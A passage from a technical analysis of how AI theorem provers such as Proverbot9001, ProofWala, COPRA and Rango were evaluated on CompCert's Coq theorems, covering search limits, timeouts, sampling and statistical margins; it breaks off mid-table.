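Predictions of single commands show the same pattern. The tool's top prediction matches the human's command 39% of the time when that command is within reach and 11% of the time otherwise. The human's command is among the top three predictions 52% of the time when it is within reach, compared with 39% for all commands. For the top five, the figures are 60% and 43%.

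However, these numbers can't all come from the same run. Subtracting the matches for commands within reach from the total leaves about 870 matches in the top three for the other commands, but only about 690 in the top five. The top five predictions include the top three, so they can't contain fewer matches. Some of the percentages are probably from an older version of the tool, like several other numbers in the paper, so differences of a few points among them are weak evidence.

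In its default configuration, Proverbot9001 can't use lemmas from other files. Thompson and colleagues describe `memval_inject_compose`, a lemma in CompCert's `Memdata.v` that extends `val_inject_compose` from values to the contents of memory. Rango proved it in four commands, the last of which applies `val_inject_compose` from `Values.v`. Proverbot9001 and Tactician both failed to prove it. Proverbot9001 may have failed because it couldn't name `val_inject_compose`, though Thompson and colleagues don't trace the cause.

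They give a similar example with `swap_cmpu_bool`, the lemma that swapping the arguments of an unsigned comparison and reversing its direction doesn't change the result. Rango's proof splits on the kinds of both values, simplifies, and rewrites with a lemma about integers from another file. All three tools also did worse on theorems in files that depend on a hundred or more other files. This may be because the lemma that finishes the proof is more often in another file, but the theorems may also be harder.

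### What counts as one command

Whether a proof falls on the short or long side of the ten-command dividing line depends on how commands are counted. `val_inject_compose` has nine commands if each full stop ends one command. Two of them are chains of four tactics joined by semicolons, so counting tactics separately gives 15. Linearising the proof makes it longer still, because `inv H` splits it into cases by the kind of value, and the tactics after the semicolon then run once in each remaining case.

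The totals for the whole test differ just as much. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues count 13,203 linearised commands across the 501 theorems, an average of 26 each, while Thakur and colleagues extracted 6,199 steps from the same theorems. Most of the difference is presumably because Sanchez-Stern and colleagues unroll compound commands, though different versions of CompCert could also contribute.

The first table appears to use the original lengths of the human proofs, before linearisation. Using linearised lengths would put fewer theorems in the short row and might well change the gap between the rows. So "35% on proofs of up to ten commands" is comparable with a figure from another evaluation only if both count commands in the same way. Zhou and colleagues' 30-step threshold uses CoqStoq's own count.

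CompCert's custom tactics also shorten proofs. `inv` inverts a hypothesis, deletes it and substitutes the resulting equations in one command. `TrivialExists` replaces what would otherwise be several steps at the end of the four-command proof of `eval_mulhs`. A tool benefits from such a tactic if its training proofs use it often enough. Otherwise, the theorem is harder than its proof length suggests.

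Of the 97 proofs that Proverbot9001 found, 31 are shorter than the human version. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues don't specify whether they compared these with the original or the linearised script, and a proof is more likely to be shorter than the linearised one. Either way, some theorems in the table's second row may have proofs of ten commands or fewer that nobody wrote down. Proverbot9001's proofs are usually longer than the human ones, though. On the 1,252 theorems that all three tools proved in the comparison by Thompson and colleagues, its proofs averaged 6.7 tactics and the human ones 4.0.

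The length of the human proof is still a useful measure of difficulty, since it predicts success for tools as different as Proverbot9001 and RAIN, but it partly reflects style. After ten attempts per theorem, RAIN had proved 95 of the 100 theorems, including every one whose human proof had more than 50 steps. Three of the five it failed to prove had human proofs of 30 steps or fewer. All five came from a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is written in a very compact style with its own specialised tactics, and none came from CompCert.

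### Kinds of lemma

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues don't report Proverbot9001's results by file or by kind of lemma, and the tool's website has no such breakdown either. It is therefore unclear whether Proverbot9001 does better on arithmetic than on memory, or on instruction selection than on simulation proofs. Claims about kinds of lemma rest on examples, such as the success on `eval_mulhs` and the later failure on `memval_inject_compose`.

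The length of a lemma's proof is a rough guide to whether the tool could prove it. The main simulation theorem for a pass is likely to have a long proof, and the tool proved only 3% of theorems with long proofs. By contrast, many lemmas about smart constructors have proofs of only a few commands. But these are only tendencies, and even the final correctness theorem for the entire compiler has a one-line proof.

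Zhang and colleagues looked at the form of the statements, using 8,879 theorems from 24 projects and six tools, including Proverbot9001. Success rates were lower for statements with more logical and mathematical symbols, and lowest for theorems containing "and", "or" or "not". They were also lower when the human proof relied on an earlier lemma. These patterns may apply to CompCert, where statements often have several hypotheses and proofs rely heavily on previous results.

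Proverbot9001's success rate had the strongest negative correlation with symbol count, so Zhang and colleagues single out the tool as especially vulnerable to it. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a value near −1 means only that the points lie close to a falling line, which could be steep or nearly flat.

They also conclude that the tools struggle with higher-order theorems, which, roughly, quantify over functions or properties. But they classified a theorem as first-order if CoqHammer could prove it and as higher-order if it couldn't, so a first-order theorem that was too hard for CoqHammer would be counted as higher-order. The finding may therefore mean little more than that theorems that are hard for one automatic tool are also hard for others.

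## How search limits change the percentage

Proverbot9001 proves from 5% to 19% of the 501 test theorems with the same trained networks, depending on its search limits. In an appendix, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues vary the search width (commands tried per proof state) and the search depth (commands in a row on one obligation). None of these runs used CoqHammer.

| Width | Depth | Commands in a full tree | Theorems proved | Share of 501 |
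|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 28 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 26 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 120 | 70 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 126 | 81 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 1,092 | 97 | 19.4% |

The third column is calculated from the width and depth, assuming every command succeeds. At width 3, a tree of depth 2 has 3 + 9 = 12 commands, one of depth 4 has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120, and one of depth 6 has 1,092.

Increasing the search tree from 12 commands to 120 adds 44 theorems, and a further ninefold increase adds 27. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, searching to depth 8, a tree of 9,840 commands, would add about 17 more. That is a guess from three data points, and Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report nothing deeper than 6.

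Real searches usually run fewer commands than a full tree contains, because Coq rejects many of them and the tool abandons branches that make no progress. But a command that splits a goal can make the search larger, since each new obligation needs its own search. The search stops when it finds a proof, so most of the work goes into theorems the tool never proves. There were 404 of these even at the most generous setting.

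For the same amount of work, searching deeper seems to help more than searching wider. Width 2 at depth 6 and width 3 at depth 4 allow almost the same number of commands, but the first proves 81 theorems and the second 70. The two smallest searches in the table show the same pattern more weakly. This is probably because the third-ranked prediction is seldom needed. Without a time limit, a wider search should find nearly all the proofs that a narrower one finds. So about 28 theorems have a proof that uses only top-ranked predictions, another 53 need the second choice somewhere, and only 16 need the third.

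Another appendix gives the default width as 5. At depth 6, the full search tree for that width has 19,530 commands, about 18 times as many as at width 3. There is no published count of lemmas proved at width 5 with the usual training data.

### Long proofs under a limit of six

The depth limit applies to each obligation separately, so a long proof can still fit under it. If every command split its obligation in two until the last level, a proof of depth six could have 63 commands (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). CompCert's definitions often split into more than two cases, which allows much longer proofs.

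A tool that counted every command in the script towards a limit of six could not find Proverbot9001's 267-command proof. A depth limit of 6 therefore allows longer proofs here than it might in a paper that counts differently.

### Whether the 2020 runs had a timeout

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report no limit on clock time in the main text or appendices. Later papers suggest that there was no time limit per theorem. In *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) state that Proverbot9001 doesn't use a timeout-based search, so they decline to compare it with their own tool by time. Thompson and colleagues, who include Sanchez-Stern, also describe it as running with depth limits instead of timeouts. In *ProofCoop*, Kaufman, First and colleagues (2026) likewise write that a branch ends when the search reaches the depth limit or when every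 command the model proposes fails.

The Proverbot9001 code includes a script, *parallel-search-report.sh*, for the CompCert test. It runs the search program on each test file in a list, five at a time by default. It sets no time limit, but it passes on any options the user adds. The script is weaker evidence than the papers because it may have changed since 2020.

A time limit on single commands is harder to rule out. Some Coq tactics, such as `eauto`, run their own searches, which can take a very long time. One such command could delay an entire file, so the search program probably stops commands that run too long. This would have little effect on the count of 97, since it would only exclude commands that would have succeeded with more time.

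CoqHammer calls external provers, which normally run under a time limit, but the paper doesn't give one. The developers used two machines, one with four processor cores and one with eight, and don't specify which runs took place on which. This hardly matters for the 97 proofs, but the count of 138 with CoqHammer might have been slightly different on other hardware.

### What a timeout measures

Most later tools search until they reach a time limit. The resulting percentage is close to what users care about, which is how much the tool can prove in a short wait, but it also depends on the machine, the speed of the model and how well the software uses several processors.

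Thakur and colleagues measured how the number of processors affects ProofWala, which runs candidate commands in parallel on copies of the proof assistant. They used the Lean version of miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 competition-style mathematics problems. Going from 8 processors to 20 raised the share proved in at least one of five attempts from 22.54% (55 problems) to 26.23% (64 problems). The average proving time fell from 83 to 75 seconds.

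Those nine problems came from hardware alone. For comparison, the paper mainly tested whether training on both Coq and Lean helps, and on miniF2F the model trained on both proved only two more problems than the one trained on Lean. A reader who saw 22.54% and 26.23% in two different papers would naturally attribute the difference to a better model.

Nobody has repeated the processor experiment on CompCert, but the ProofWala timings give a rough upper bound on the effect. The time limit was 600 seconds, and the model trained on both languages took 60 seconds on average. If that average covers the proofs it found, at most a fifth of them took more than 300 seconds, because a larger share would push the average above 60. A machine half as fast would therefore lose at most a fifth of the proofs, and probably far fewer.

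The percentage also depends on what counts toward the time limit. Thompson and colleagues gave Rango ten minutes per theorem, not counting the time to load and compile the file. Rango builds a proof one randomly sampled command at a time and starts over whenever Coq reports an error, until time runs out, so a faster machine gets more tries.

The search method also affects how many theorems a tool proves in ten minutes. On a sample of 500 theorems from several projects, Rango proved 150 with this restarting method. With the same model and best-first search, which always extends the most promising partial proof, it proved 142 or 125, depending on how it generated candidate commands.

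A timeout can also change which settings are best. Raising the depth limit rarely makes Proverbot9001 miss a proof if the search has no timeout. But with a ten-minute timeout, a depth-first search could use all its time deep in a useless branch and never reach a short proof in the next branch.

### Queries and attempts

A query cap limits how many times a tool may call its model on one theorem. Thakur and colleagues used one in their 2023 paper for COPRA, an agent that asks OpenAI's GPT-4 for one command at a time and shows it the errors from earlier commands. They argue that clock time depends too much on hardware and network delays, whereas the number of queries reflects how well the model guides the search.

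The argument is reasonable, but a query cap ignores how long each query takes. On miniF2F, a query took COPRA about 13 seconds, including the time to run the command. ReProver, a Lean prover with a much smaller model, needed about half a second. In their successful searches, COPRA used 7 queries on average and ReProver 123, a ratio of 17. In elapsed time, COPRA was faster by a factor of only 2.6. Thakur and colleagues point out that both measures give the same winner, which is true here, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the measure used.

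COPRA's runs also had a time limit. They were capped at 60 queries or 10 minutes, whichever came first. At the miniF2F pace, 60 queries would take more than 13 minutes, so long searches must often have reached the time limit first. The CompCert queries were probably no faster, since their prompts were about four times as long as the miniF2F ones.

Raising both limits made little difference to COPRA. With 100 queries and 1,200 seconds, it proved 75 of the miniF2F problems instead of 73.

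A low query cap particularly disadvantages depth-first search. Thakur and colleagues count each command as one query. In a full tree of width 3 and depth 6, the first 364 commands all lie on or below the top-ranked opening command, so a Proverbot9001 search stopped after 60 queries may never try its second choice for the opening command. Rejected commands and abandoned branches make the real tree smaller, but the tool's developers designed it for a search that runs to the end, and a 60-query cap does not test it under that condition.

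The number of attempts is another limit. Pass@k is the share of theorems proved in at least one of k attempts. Allowing more attempts favours tools whose attempts differ from one another, and can change which tool proves more theorems. ProofWala's better model proved 90 of the 501 theorems in one attempt and 110 in five, while Proverbot9001 proved 97. Extra attempts would presumably not help Proverbot9001, because it works through its predictions in a fixed order and would repeat the same search. Extra attempts also take time. If ProofWala's ten-minute limit applied to each attempt, five could take 50 minutes.

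### Which percentages can be compared

The published runs on CompCert used these limits:

| Tool | Limits | CompCert theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001, 2020 | width 3, depth 6 per obligation | 501 |
| CoqGym's prover, 2020 | not reported | 501 |
| CoqHammer, 2020 | one call | 501 |
| COPRA | 60 queries or 600 seconds | 118 of the 501 |
| ProofWala | 600 seconds, one to five attempts | 501 |
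| Rango | 600 seconds after loading, with a GPU | 6,091 |
| Tactician | 600 seconds, one processor | 6,091 |
| Proverbot9001, run by Thompson and colleagues | depth limit, one processor | 6,091 |

Comparisons within a single row are the cleanest. The 2020 runs at different widths and depths differ in one setting at a time, and ProofWala tested its models on the same theorems, with the same search method and timeout.

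Rango and Tactician were tested on the same theorems with the same ten-minute limit, but only Rango had a graphics processor (GPU), which Tactician can't use. The results therefore compare the tools fairly as people would run them, but are a less fair comparison of the ideas behind them.

Thompson and colleagues report that Proverbot9001's searches mostly failed before ten minutes were up, leaving time unused that Rango and Tactician could use. A deeper search might have found more proofs in that time, so some of Rango's lead over Proverbot9001 may come from the search limits. In the 2020 runs, increasing the depth from 4 to 6 raised the number of proofs by 39%, though the next increase would surely add less.

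ProofWala and the 2020 version of Proverbot9001 were tested on the same 501 theorems, but ProofWala's search had a time limit and Proverbot9001's had a depth limit. Each percentage measures how the tool performed under the limits its developers chose. A modest change to either tool's limits could produce a gap of two or three points, so a gap that small doesn't show which model predicts commands better.

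COPRA was tested on 118 theorems, most of which Proverbot9001 had already proved, so its percentage isn't comparable with the others. Thakur and colleagues compare the two tools on those theorems with equal numbers of queries. That comparison is valid for small numbers of queries, subject to the reservation about depth-first search.

The missing limits for CoqGym's prover are less of a problem than they look, because a more generous search can't fully explain why Proverbot9001 proved about four times as many theorems in 2020. At width 1, where it runs only its top prediction and doesn't search, Proverbot9001 still proved 28 theorems, slightly more than CoqGym's prover did.

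## Later tools on the same theorems

Two later tools have been run on the 2020 test, ProofWala on all of it and COPRA on 118 of its theorems. ProofWala's scores are close to Proverbot9001's. COPRA proved 57 of the 118, or 48%, but because of how those theorems were chosen, this shows only that it can prove at least 11% of the full test.

### ProofWala on all 501 theorems

Thakur and colleagues built ProofWala's model from CodeT5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters already trained on program code. They trained it further on pairs of a proof state and the command a human ran next. The model takes the goals and hypotheses as text and writes a command piece by piece, so in principle it can write any command that Coq accepts, including those with several arguments, which Proverbot9001 can't produce.

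Thakur and colleagues tested two versions of their model on CompCert. The Coq-only version learned from 205,604 proof steps from CompCert's training files, the general mathematics library MathComp and the geometry library GeoCoq. The bilingual version learned from the same steps plus 237,003 from Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean. The training text doesn't label which proof assistant each proof state came from.

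Both models trained for 34,000 rounds of 128 examples. That is about 21 passes over the Coq data but only 10 over the combined data, so the bilingual model trained on each CompCert step about half as often. It still did at least as well on CompCert.

To find a whole proof, ProofWala uses beam search, which extends several promising partial proofs side by side and drops the least probable ones. The beam width was 32 and the time limit 600 seconds. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

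| Attempts | Coq-only model | Bilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 (17.56%) | 90 (17.96%) |
| 2 | 94 (18.76%) | 99 (19.76%) |
| 3 | 96 (19.16%) | 103 (20.56%) |
| 4 | 99 (19.76%) | 106 (21.16%) |
| 5 | 104 (20.76%) | 110 (21.96%) |

The bilingual model proved nine more theorems when given a second attempt. Training on Lean data helped less, adding two theorems with one attempt and six with five.

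Thakur and colleagues write that the bilingual model outperforms Proverbot9001 on CompCert, but this is true only from the second attempt onwards. On the first attempt, the model proved 90 theorems, compared with Proverbot9001's 97. After five attempts it had proved 110, still well below the 138 that Proverbot9001 proved with CoqHammer's help in 2020.

It's a little surprising that a much larger model, trained on more proofs, did about as well as Proverbot9001's small networks. Thakur and colleagues drew the tree of proof states for a subset of the searches, keeping only the commands that Coq accepted. For the bilingual model on CompCert, the trees averaged 8.3 states, with about 1.6 accepted commands leading out of each state. The beam width of 32 allowed many more. Most of the model's suggestions must therefore have been duplicates or commands that Coq rejected, which may be one reason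 it didn't do much better.

In that case a longer time limit would have helped only a little. Thakur and colleagues observe that the models trained on a single proof assistant often stopped early because none of their suggestions extended the tree. The bilingual model's proofs took 60 seconds on average, a tenth of the limit, which also fits this.

The size of the trees also limits the length of the proofs. A path has one fewer step than it has states, so if the subset's average of 8.3 states per tree is typical, the proofs ProofWala found on CompCert average at most 7.3 steps.

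ProofWala's score may not be the best a language model could have done at the time. The software can train any model from Hugging Face, a large public collection, and Thakur and colleagues present CodeT5 as one example. They describe their main contribution as the software itself, which handles the proof assistants Coq and Lean in the same way. To test transfer between the two, they needed several models trained under identical conditions, which takes much less computing with small models. Even so, training took about three days on 16 GPU nodes.

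### COPRA's search with GPT-4

COPRA dates from 2023, when researchers were starting to build provers on general-purpose chat models. The first version of its paper, *A Language-Agent Approach to Formal Theorem-Proving* by Thakur, Wen and Chaudhuri (2023), describes a search that uses a language model with no extra training on proofs. For CompCert, COPRA used GPT-4-turbo.

COPRA sends the model the current obligations, the commands that led to them and any commands that have already failed in this state. If Coq rejected the last command, the prompt includes the error message. The model replies with one command, which COPRA runs in Coq. If Coq rejects the command, or if the new state is at least as hard as an earlier one (a rule taken from Proverbot9001), COPRA adds the command to the list of failures and queries the model again. After a few queries in the same state, it backs up to the previous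 state.

When this fails, COPRA starts again with retrieval. It uses a keyword search to find lemmas and definitions that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. The two attempts share the limit of 60 queries and ten minutes.

One of the lemmas COPRA proved, `set_locals_lessdef`, concerns environments, which record the value of each variable. One environment is less defined than another if each of its values is equal to or less defined than the other's value for the same variable. The lemma states that setting the same list of local variables in both environments preserves this relation. COPRA's proof takes seven commands and uses induction on the list. The case of the empty list is immediate. For a nonempty list, the proof applies `set_var_lessdef`, which covers setting a single variable, then the induction hypothesis, and finally `Val.lessdef_refl`, the fact that every value is less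 defined than or equal to itself.

That last lemma comes from CompCert's file about values, so Proverbot9001 couldn't have written this proof in its default configuration. Thakur and colleagues take such proofs as evidence that COPRA makes good use of retrieved lemmas. They may be right, but GPT-4 could also have known the lemmas' names from CompCert's public source code. Thakur and colleagues also call the printed examples long, but none has more than about seven commands, so all of them count as short in the 2020 breakdown.

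Several of the examples concern machine locations (registers and stack slots), and `set_locals_lessdef` belongs to the proof of the instruction-selection pass. The files on those two subjects were presumably among the 13 in the test that Sanchez-Stern and colleagues didn't name.

### What the search added to GPT-4

Thakur and colleagues also showed the models an example and asked them to write a whole proof at once. GPT-4 proved 36 of the 118 theorems this way and GPT-3.5 proved 10, compared with COPRA's 57. All three results cover the same theorems, so the choice of sample doesn't invalidate the comparison.

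COPRA also had up to 60 queries per theorem, so some of its lead over GPT-4 might come from having more tries. Thakur and colleagues tested this on miniF2F, the competition problems in Lean, by giving plain GPT-4 as many attempts at each problem as COPRA had used queries. GPT-4's success rate rose only from 13.5% to 16.0%, while COPRA without retrieval reached 26.6%. Most of COPRA's advantage there must have come from seeing proof states and error messages. The same is probably true on CompCert, but they don't report the same test for it.

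Backtracking seems to have mattered less, since COPRA still proved 24.6% of the miniF2F problems without it. Thakur and colleagues found that backtracking helps mainly with longer or more complex proofs, so it may help more on CompCert.

The abstract of the first version of the COPRA paper says that COPRA "significantly" outperforms trained provers at finding proofs quickly, on miniF2F and CompCert together. A later version says that on CompCert alone, COPRA "slightly outperforms" Proverbot9001 when both get the same number of queries.

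If COPRA's slight lead holds at 60 queries, Proverbot9001 had proved at most 56 of the 118 theorems by then. Its full search proves 98, so at least 42 of its proofs would have taken more than 60 queries. COPRA proved only 57 theorems altogether, so it failed on at least 41 that Proverbot9001 can prove. This suggests that GPT-4 needed fewer tries to find an easy proof, while Proverbot9001 could keep trying for much longer.

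### From 118 theorems back to 501

The 118 theorems are not a random sample. Thakur and colleagues included all 98 theorems that Proverbot9001 had proved, by their count, and drew the other 20 at random from the remaining 403. (The 2020 paper gives 97. They don't explain the extra theorem, which may come from running a newer version of the tool.)

The COPRA evaluation used a subset of the 501 theorems because of the cost. Its prompts for CompCert averaged about 3,200 tokens with retrieval, so a search that used all 60 queries would send about 190,000 tokens. A run on all 501 theorems could have sent nearly 100 million.

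For fairness, the sample included all 98 of Proverbot9001's successes. This was reasonable for comparing how quickly the two tools find proofs, because a random sample of 118 would have contained only about 23 theorems that Proverbot9001 can prove, too few for a precise comparison.

Because of this choice, a percentage of the 118 is a poor guide to performance on the full test. Proverbot9001 proves 83% of this sample (98 of 118) but about 19% of the 501. COPRA's 48% is inflated for the same reason, though not necessarily by the same amount.

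The results can be reweighted. Suppose y of COPRA's 57 successes were among the 20 random theorems. Those 20 represent 403, so each success among them counts for about 20 theorems. The other 57 − y successes count once each. The estimated success rate on the full test is then

((57 − y) + 403y/20) / 501

| Successes among the 20 (y) | Estimated rate on the 501 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 19% |
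| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 50% |

Each additional success among the 20 theorems raises the estimate by nearly four points. Thakur and colleagues report only the total of 57, so y is unknown. Proverbot9001 had proved none of the 20, which suggests that y was small, but GPT-4 could use lemmas and write commands that Proverbot9001 couldn't, so y may not have been very small.

Even if y were known, COPRA's rate on the full test would remain uncertain. If COPRA proved two of the 20, the 95% interval for its rate on the 403 theorems outside the 98 would run from 1% to 32%. Adding its 55 successes among the 98 gives a rate of between 12% and 36% on all 501. The experiment therefore shows that COPRA would have proved at least 57 of the 501 theorems, but not whether it would have proved more or fewer than Proverbot9001.

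### The margin of error on 97 out of 501

Proverbot9001 proved 97 of the 501 theorems, or 19.36%. That figure has no sampling error for those theorems, but it is uncertain as an estimate of how the tool would do on other theorems from CompCert.

For independent random draws, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n theorems is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here that is

√(0.194 × 0.806 / 501) ≈ 0.018

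or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, which gives 19.4% plus or minus 3.5 points.

But Sanchez-Stern and colleagues sampled whole files, so the theorems aren't independent. An extra theorem from a file already in the test adds less information than one from a new file.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They multiply the variance by

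1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two items are if they come from the same group. With 501 theorems in 13 files, m is about 38.5. Nobody has published success rates for the individual files, so ρ has to be guessed:

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent theorems | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | ±3.5 points |
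| 0.05 | 174 | ±5.9 points |
| 0.1 | 105 | ±7.5 points |

A ρ of 0.05 means that the tool's underlying success rate varies from file to file with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The variation could well be larger, because CompCert's files differ so much. The table also assumes that the files have equal numbers of theorems, and a few large files would make the margins wider still.

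So a margin of about six points seems more realistic than 3.5. The same applies to ProofWala, which was tested on the same 13 files. Adding more theorems from those files would help very little, but testing on more files would help much more. Because these tools need training data, the usual way to test on more files is to divide CompCert into several parts and hold out each part in turn.

### Comparing two tools on the same theorems

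Despite these margins, a gap of two or three points between tools can be meaningful when both are tested on the same theorems. An unusually easy file raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the luck in choosing the files.

A comparison should therefore look at each theorem separately. Only the theorems that one tool proves and the other doesn't are evidence that one tool is better. If the tools are equally good, each of these theorems is equally likely to have been proved by either one, so the comparison should test whether the split is too uneven to be luck.

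Take Proverbot9001's 97 theorems and the 110 that ProofWala's bilingual model proved in five attempts. The gap is 13, but what it means depends on the overlap:

| Proved by both | Only by ProofWala | Only by Proverbot9001 | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 13 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 80 | 30 | 17 | 8% |
| 60 | 50 | 37 | 20% |

In the first row, ProofWala proves everything that Proverbot9001 does and 13 theorems more, which would be strong evidence that it is better on theorems like these. In the last row, the two tools are good at different things and the gap could easily be luck. (The different search limits are a separate problem, which no statistical test can fix.)

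Thakur and colleagues compare only the totals, even though they had already listed the theorems Proverbot9001 proves when they chose the sample for COPRA. The overlap is therefore unknown.

The totals are enough to conclude that the difference between COPRA and plain GPT-4 is unlikely to be luck. COPRA proved 57 theorems and GPT-4 proved 36. In the least favourable case, where they proved no theorem in common, a split like this has only a 4% chance of arising by luck. Any overlap makes the evidence stronger, and there was surely a lot.

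Thakur and colleagues did run a paired test on their own two ProofWala models. They used a bootstrap, which draws theorems at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. It does this many times, recalculating the difference between the models each time to see how much it varies. For CompCert the p-value was 0.191, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the six-theorem advantage from adding Lean could easily be chance.

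The p-value also allows a rough estimate of how many theorems only one of the two models proved. If it is one-sided and refers to the totals after five attempts, a gap of 6 with p = 0.191 implies about 47 such theorems, some 26 proved by the bilingual model and 20 by the other. (A two-sided test would imply about 21.) On the one-sided reading, the two models together proved about 130 theorems, noticeably more than either did alone, even though they differ only in their training data.

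The other test sets give better evidence that training on both languages helps. The bilingual model proved 30.6% of 991 Lean theorems after five attempts, against 28.3% for a Lean-only model (p = 0.018). After further training on a Coq library of category theory, it proved 54 of 101 test theorems from that library, against 46 for the Coq-only model with the same further training (p = 0.008). The bilingual model was also slightly ahead on MathComp and GeoCoq after five attempts, though not after one. Lean data therefore probably helps a little with Coq, but the CompCert result alone is weak evidence for that.

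These p-values omit two sources of variation. Thakur and colleagues describe one trained model of each kind, and a second training run with different random choices might have changed either total by a few theorems. Resampling individual theorems also treats them as independent. Resampling whole files would be safer for CompCert, although there are only 13.

### No published run of a frontier model

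Nobody appears to have published a run of a current frontier model on these 501 theorems. GPT-4-turbo, which is three years old, seems to be the strongest model with a published result on any of them. The scores of around 20% come from a small neural network from 2020 and a language model with 220 million parameters, so they don't show what AI can prove in late 2026.

The closest recent evidence comes from other theorems, and the results vary greatly with how the model is used. At the low end, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on theorems from real Coq projects, giving each model one attempt per theorem. Three of the six proved nothing, one of them despite generating 407,025 tokens, and the best proved 12%. Every theorem the models proved had a short or medium-length human proof.

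The same study included a fixed set of Coq's automatic tactics as a baseline. Together, the models proved 11 theorems that the baseline didn't, and the baseline proved three that none of the models did. The models had one attempt with no chance to correct errors, so a missing full stop or a wrong lemma name was enough to fail. This is a severe test, closer to the few-shot runs of GPT-4 than to COPRA.

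Results are much better when a strong model can run Coq and revise its work. Zhou and colleagues' agent proved every CompCert theorem in its sample within ten attempts. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a larger task on CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Coq's own programming language. An AI coding assistant wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one compiler pass in days, whereas human experts had needed months for a closely related pass.

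The assistant on CertiCoq had that earlier proof as a model and human guidance at important points, so it succeeded partly by adapting a known technique. But many CompCert lemmas also resemble others in the project, and an agent working on the 501 theorems would have thousands of human proofs to learn from. Wang and colleagues' agents have since re-proved the whole compiler core in Lean, a much bigger job than proving any single test theorem.

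A current agent with access to Coq would therefore probably prove most of the 501 theorems. If it proved 95% of them, only about 25 would be left, too few to be much use for telling strong tools apart. That may be one reason nobody has tried it.

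## CompCert inside a larger benchmark, and models that may have seen it

Rango proved 1,977 of the 6,091 CompCert theorems in the CoqStoq benchmark, or 32.5%. Thompson and colleagues trained Rango on other projects, so they could test it on CompCert as a whole. This avoids the main statistical weakness of the 501-theorem test, its reliance on 13 files.

Rango's 32.5% isn't directly comparable with the 2020 results. When it tries to prove a theorem, Rango has access to the human proofs of earlier CompCert theorems. Its language model's original training data may also have included the proof of the theorem itself.

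### Results on the whole of CompCert

To build CoqStoq, Thompson and colleagues collected every open-source repository on GitHub that listed Coq as its main language on 5 November 2023. They kept the files that compiled in Coq 8.18 and didn't filter by popularity, since Coq itself checks that the proofs are sound. Of the 2,226 repositories, 2,208 are for training, 6 for tuning and 12 for testing. The test projects are those from the older CoqGym collection that still compiled, some that the Coq community has committed to maintaining, and CompCert, added as an example of real-world software.

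Thompson and colleagues do not describe selecting CompCert theorems by difficulty or proof length. Their count is close to the 5,941 theorems that Thakur and colleagues extracted from the 2020 training and test files, so they probably included nearly the whole project.

| Tool | CompCert theorems proved | Share of 6,091 | Share of the other 4,305 benchmark theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rango | 1,977 | 32.5% | 31.3% |
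| Tactician | 1,427 | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| Proverbot9001 | 1,308 | 21.5% | 16.2% |

Rango and Tactician had ten minutes per theorem, while Proverbot9001 had a depth limit. Thompson and colleagues' headline result is that Rango proved 29% more theorems than Tactician and 66% more than Proverbot9001 across all 12 projects. On CompCert alone, it proved 39% and 51% more, respectively.

A fourth tool, the graph neural network Graph2Tac, has no CompCert result. Its developers had trained it directly on nine of the 12 projects, including CompCert, so Thompson and colleagues compared it with Rango only on the other three.

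The paper doesn't say which proofs Proverbot9001 was trained on for this run. If it was trained on CompCert, as in 2020, most of the 6,091 theorems would have been in its training data. That could explain why it did better on CompCert than on the other projects. But its 21.5% is only slightly above the 19.4% it scored on held-out files in 2020, so even if it had seen the proofs, that can't have helped it much.

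### How Rango uses earlier proofs

Rango uses a version of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model for code, that Thompson and colleagues fine-tuned on Coq proofs. Before each command, Rango searches for similar proofs and useful lemma statements, but only in the earlier part of the current file and in the files it depends on.

To rank the proofs, Rango compares the current proof state s with every state sᵢ that occurs in an earlier proof P:

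relevance(P) = maxᵢ similarity(s, sᵢ)

The similarity score depends on the identifiers that two states share, with rare identifiers counting more than common ones. The formula takes the maximum over a proof's states, so a long proof can rank highly even if only one of its states resembles the current one. A similar word-matching formula ranks the lemma statements.

The prompt contains the theorem, the commands so far, the current state, up to 1,024 tokens of retrieved proofs and up to 512 tokens of lemmas. The model generates one command, Coq runs it, and Rango searches again from the new state.

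Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with `memval_inject_compose` from `Memdata.v`, the lemma about combining two rearrangements of memory. Rango first retrieves the proof of `val_inject_compose` from `Values.v`, the corresponding lemma about values. That proof begins by inverting both hypotheses and applying a constructor. Rango begins the same way, with `intros` followed by `inv H; inv H0; econstructor`, though copying the whole proof wouldn't work.

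After a few steps, a different proof becomes the most useful. Rango retrieves `memval_inject_incr`, an earlier lemma in `Memdata.v` whose proof ends with `eapply val_inject_incr; eauto`. That proof establishes a fact about memory contents by applying the matching fact about values. The lemma search has also found the statement of `val_inject_compose`, which Rango applies in the same way to finish the proof, with `eapply val_inject_compose; eauto`.

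### Removing each kind of retrieval

Thompson and colleagues trained versions of Rango without one or both kinds of retrieval and tested them on 500 random theorems from the benchmark. In a second experiment, on another 500 theorems, they also trained each version on randomly chosen files from all the projects. These versions had therefore been trained on other files from the projects they were tested on, much as in the 2020 split.

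| What Rango retrieves | First 500 | Second 500 | Second 500, after training on files from the same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and lemmas | 150 | 160 | 184 |
| Proofs only | 145 | 159 | 177 |
| Lemmas only | 102 | 111 | 140 |
| Nothing | 93 | 89 | 127 |

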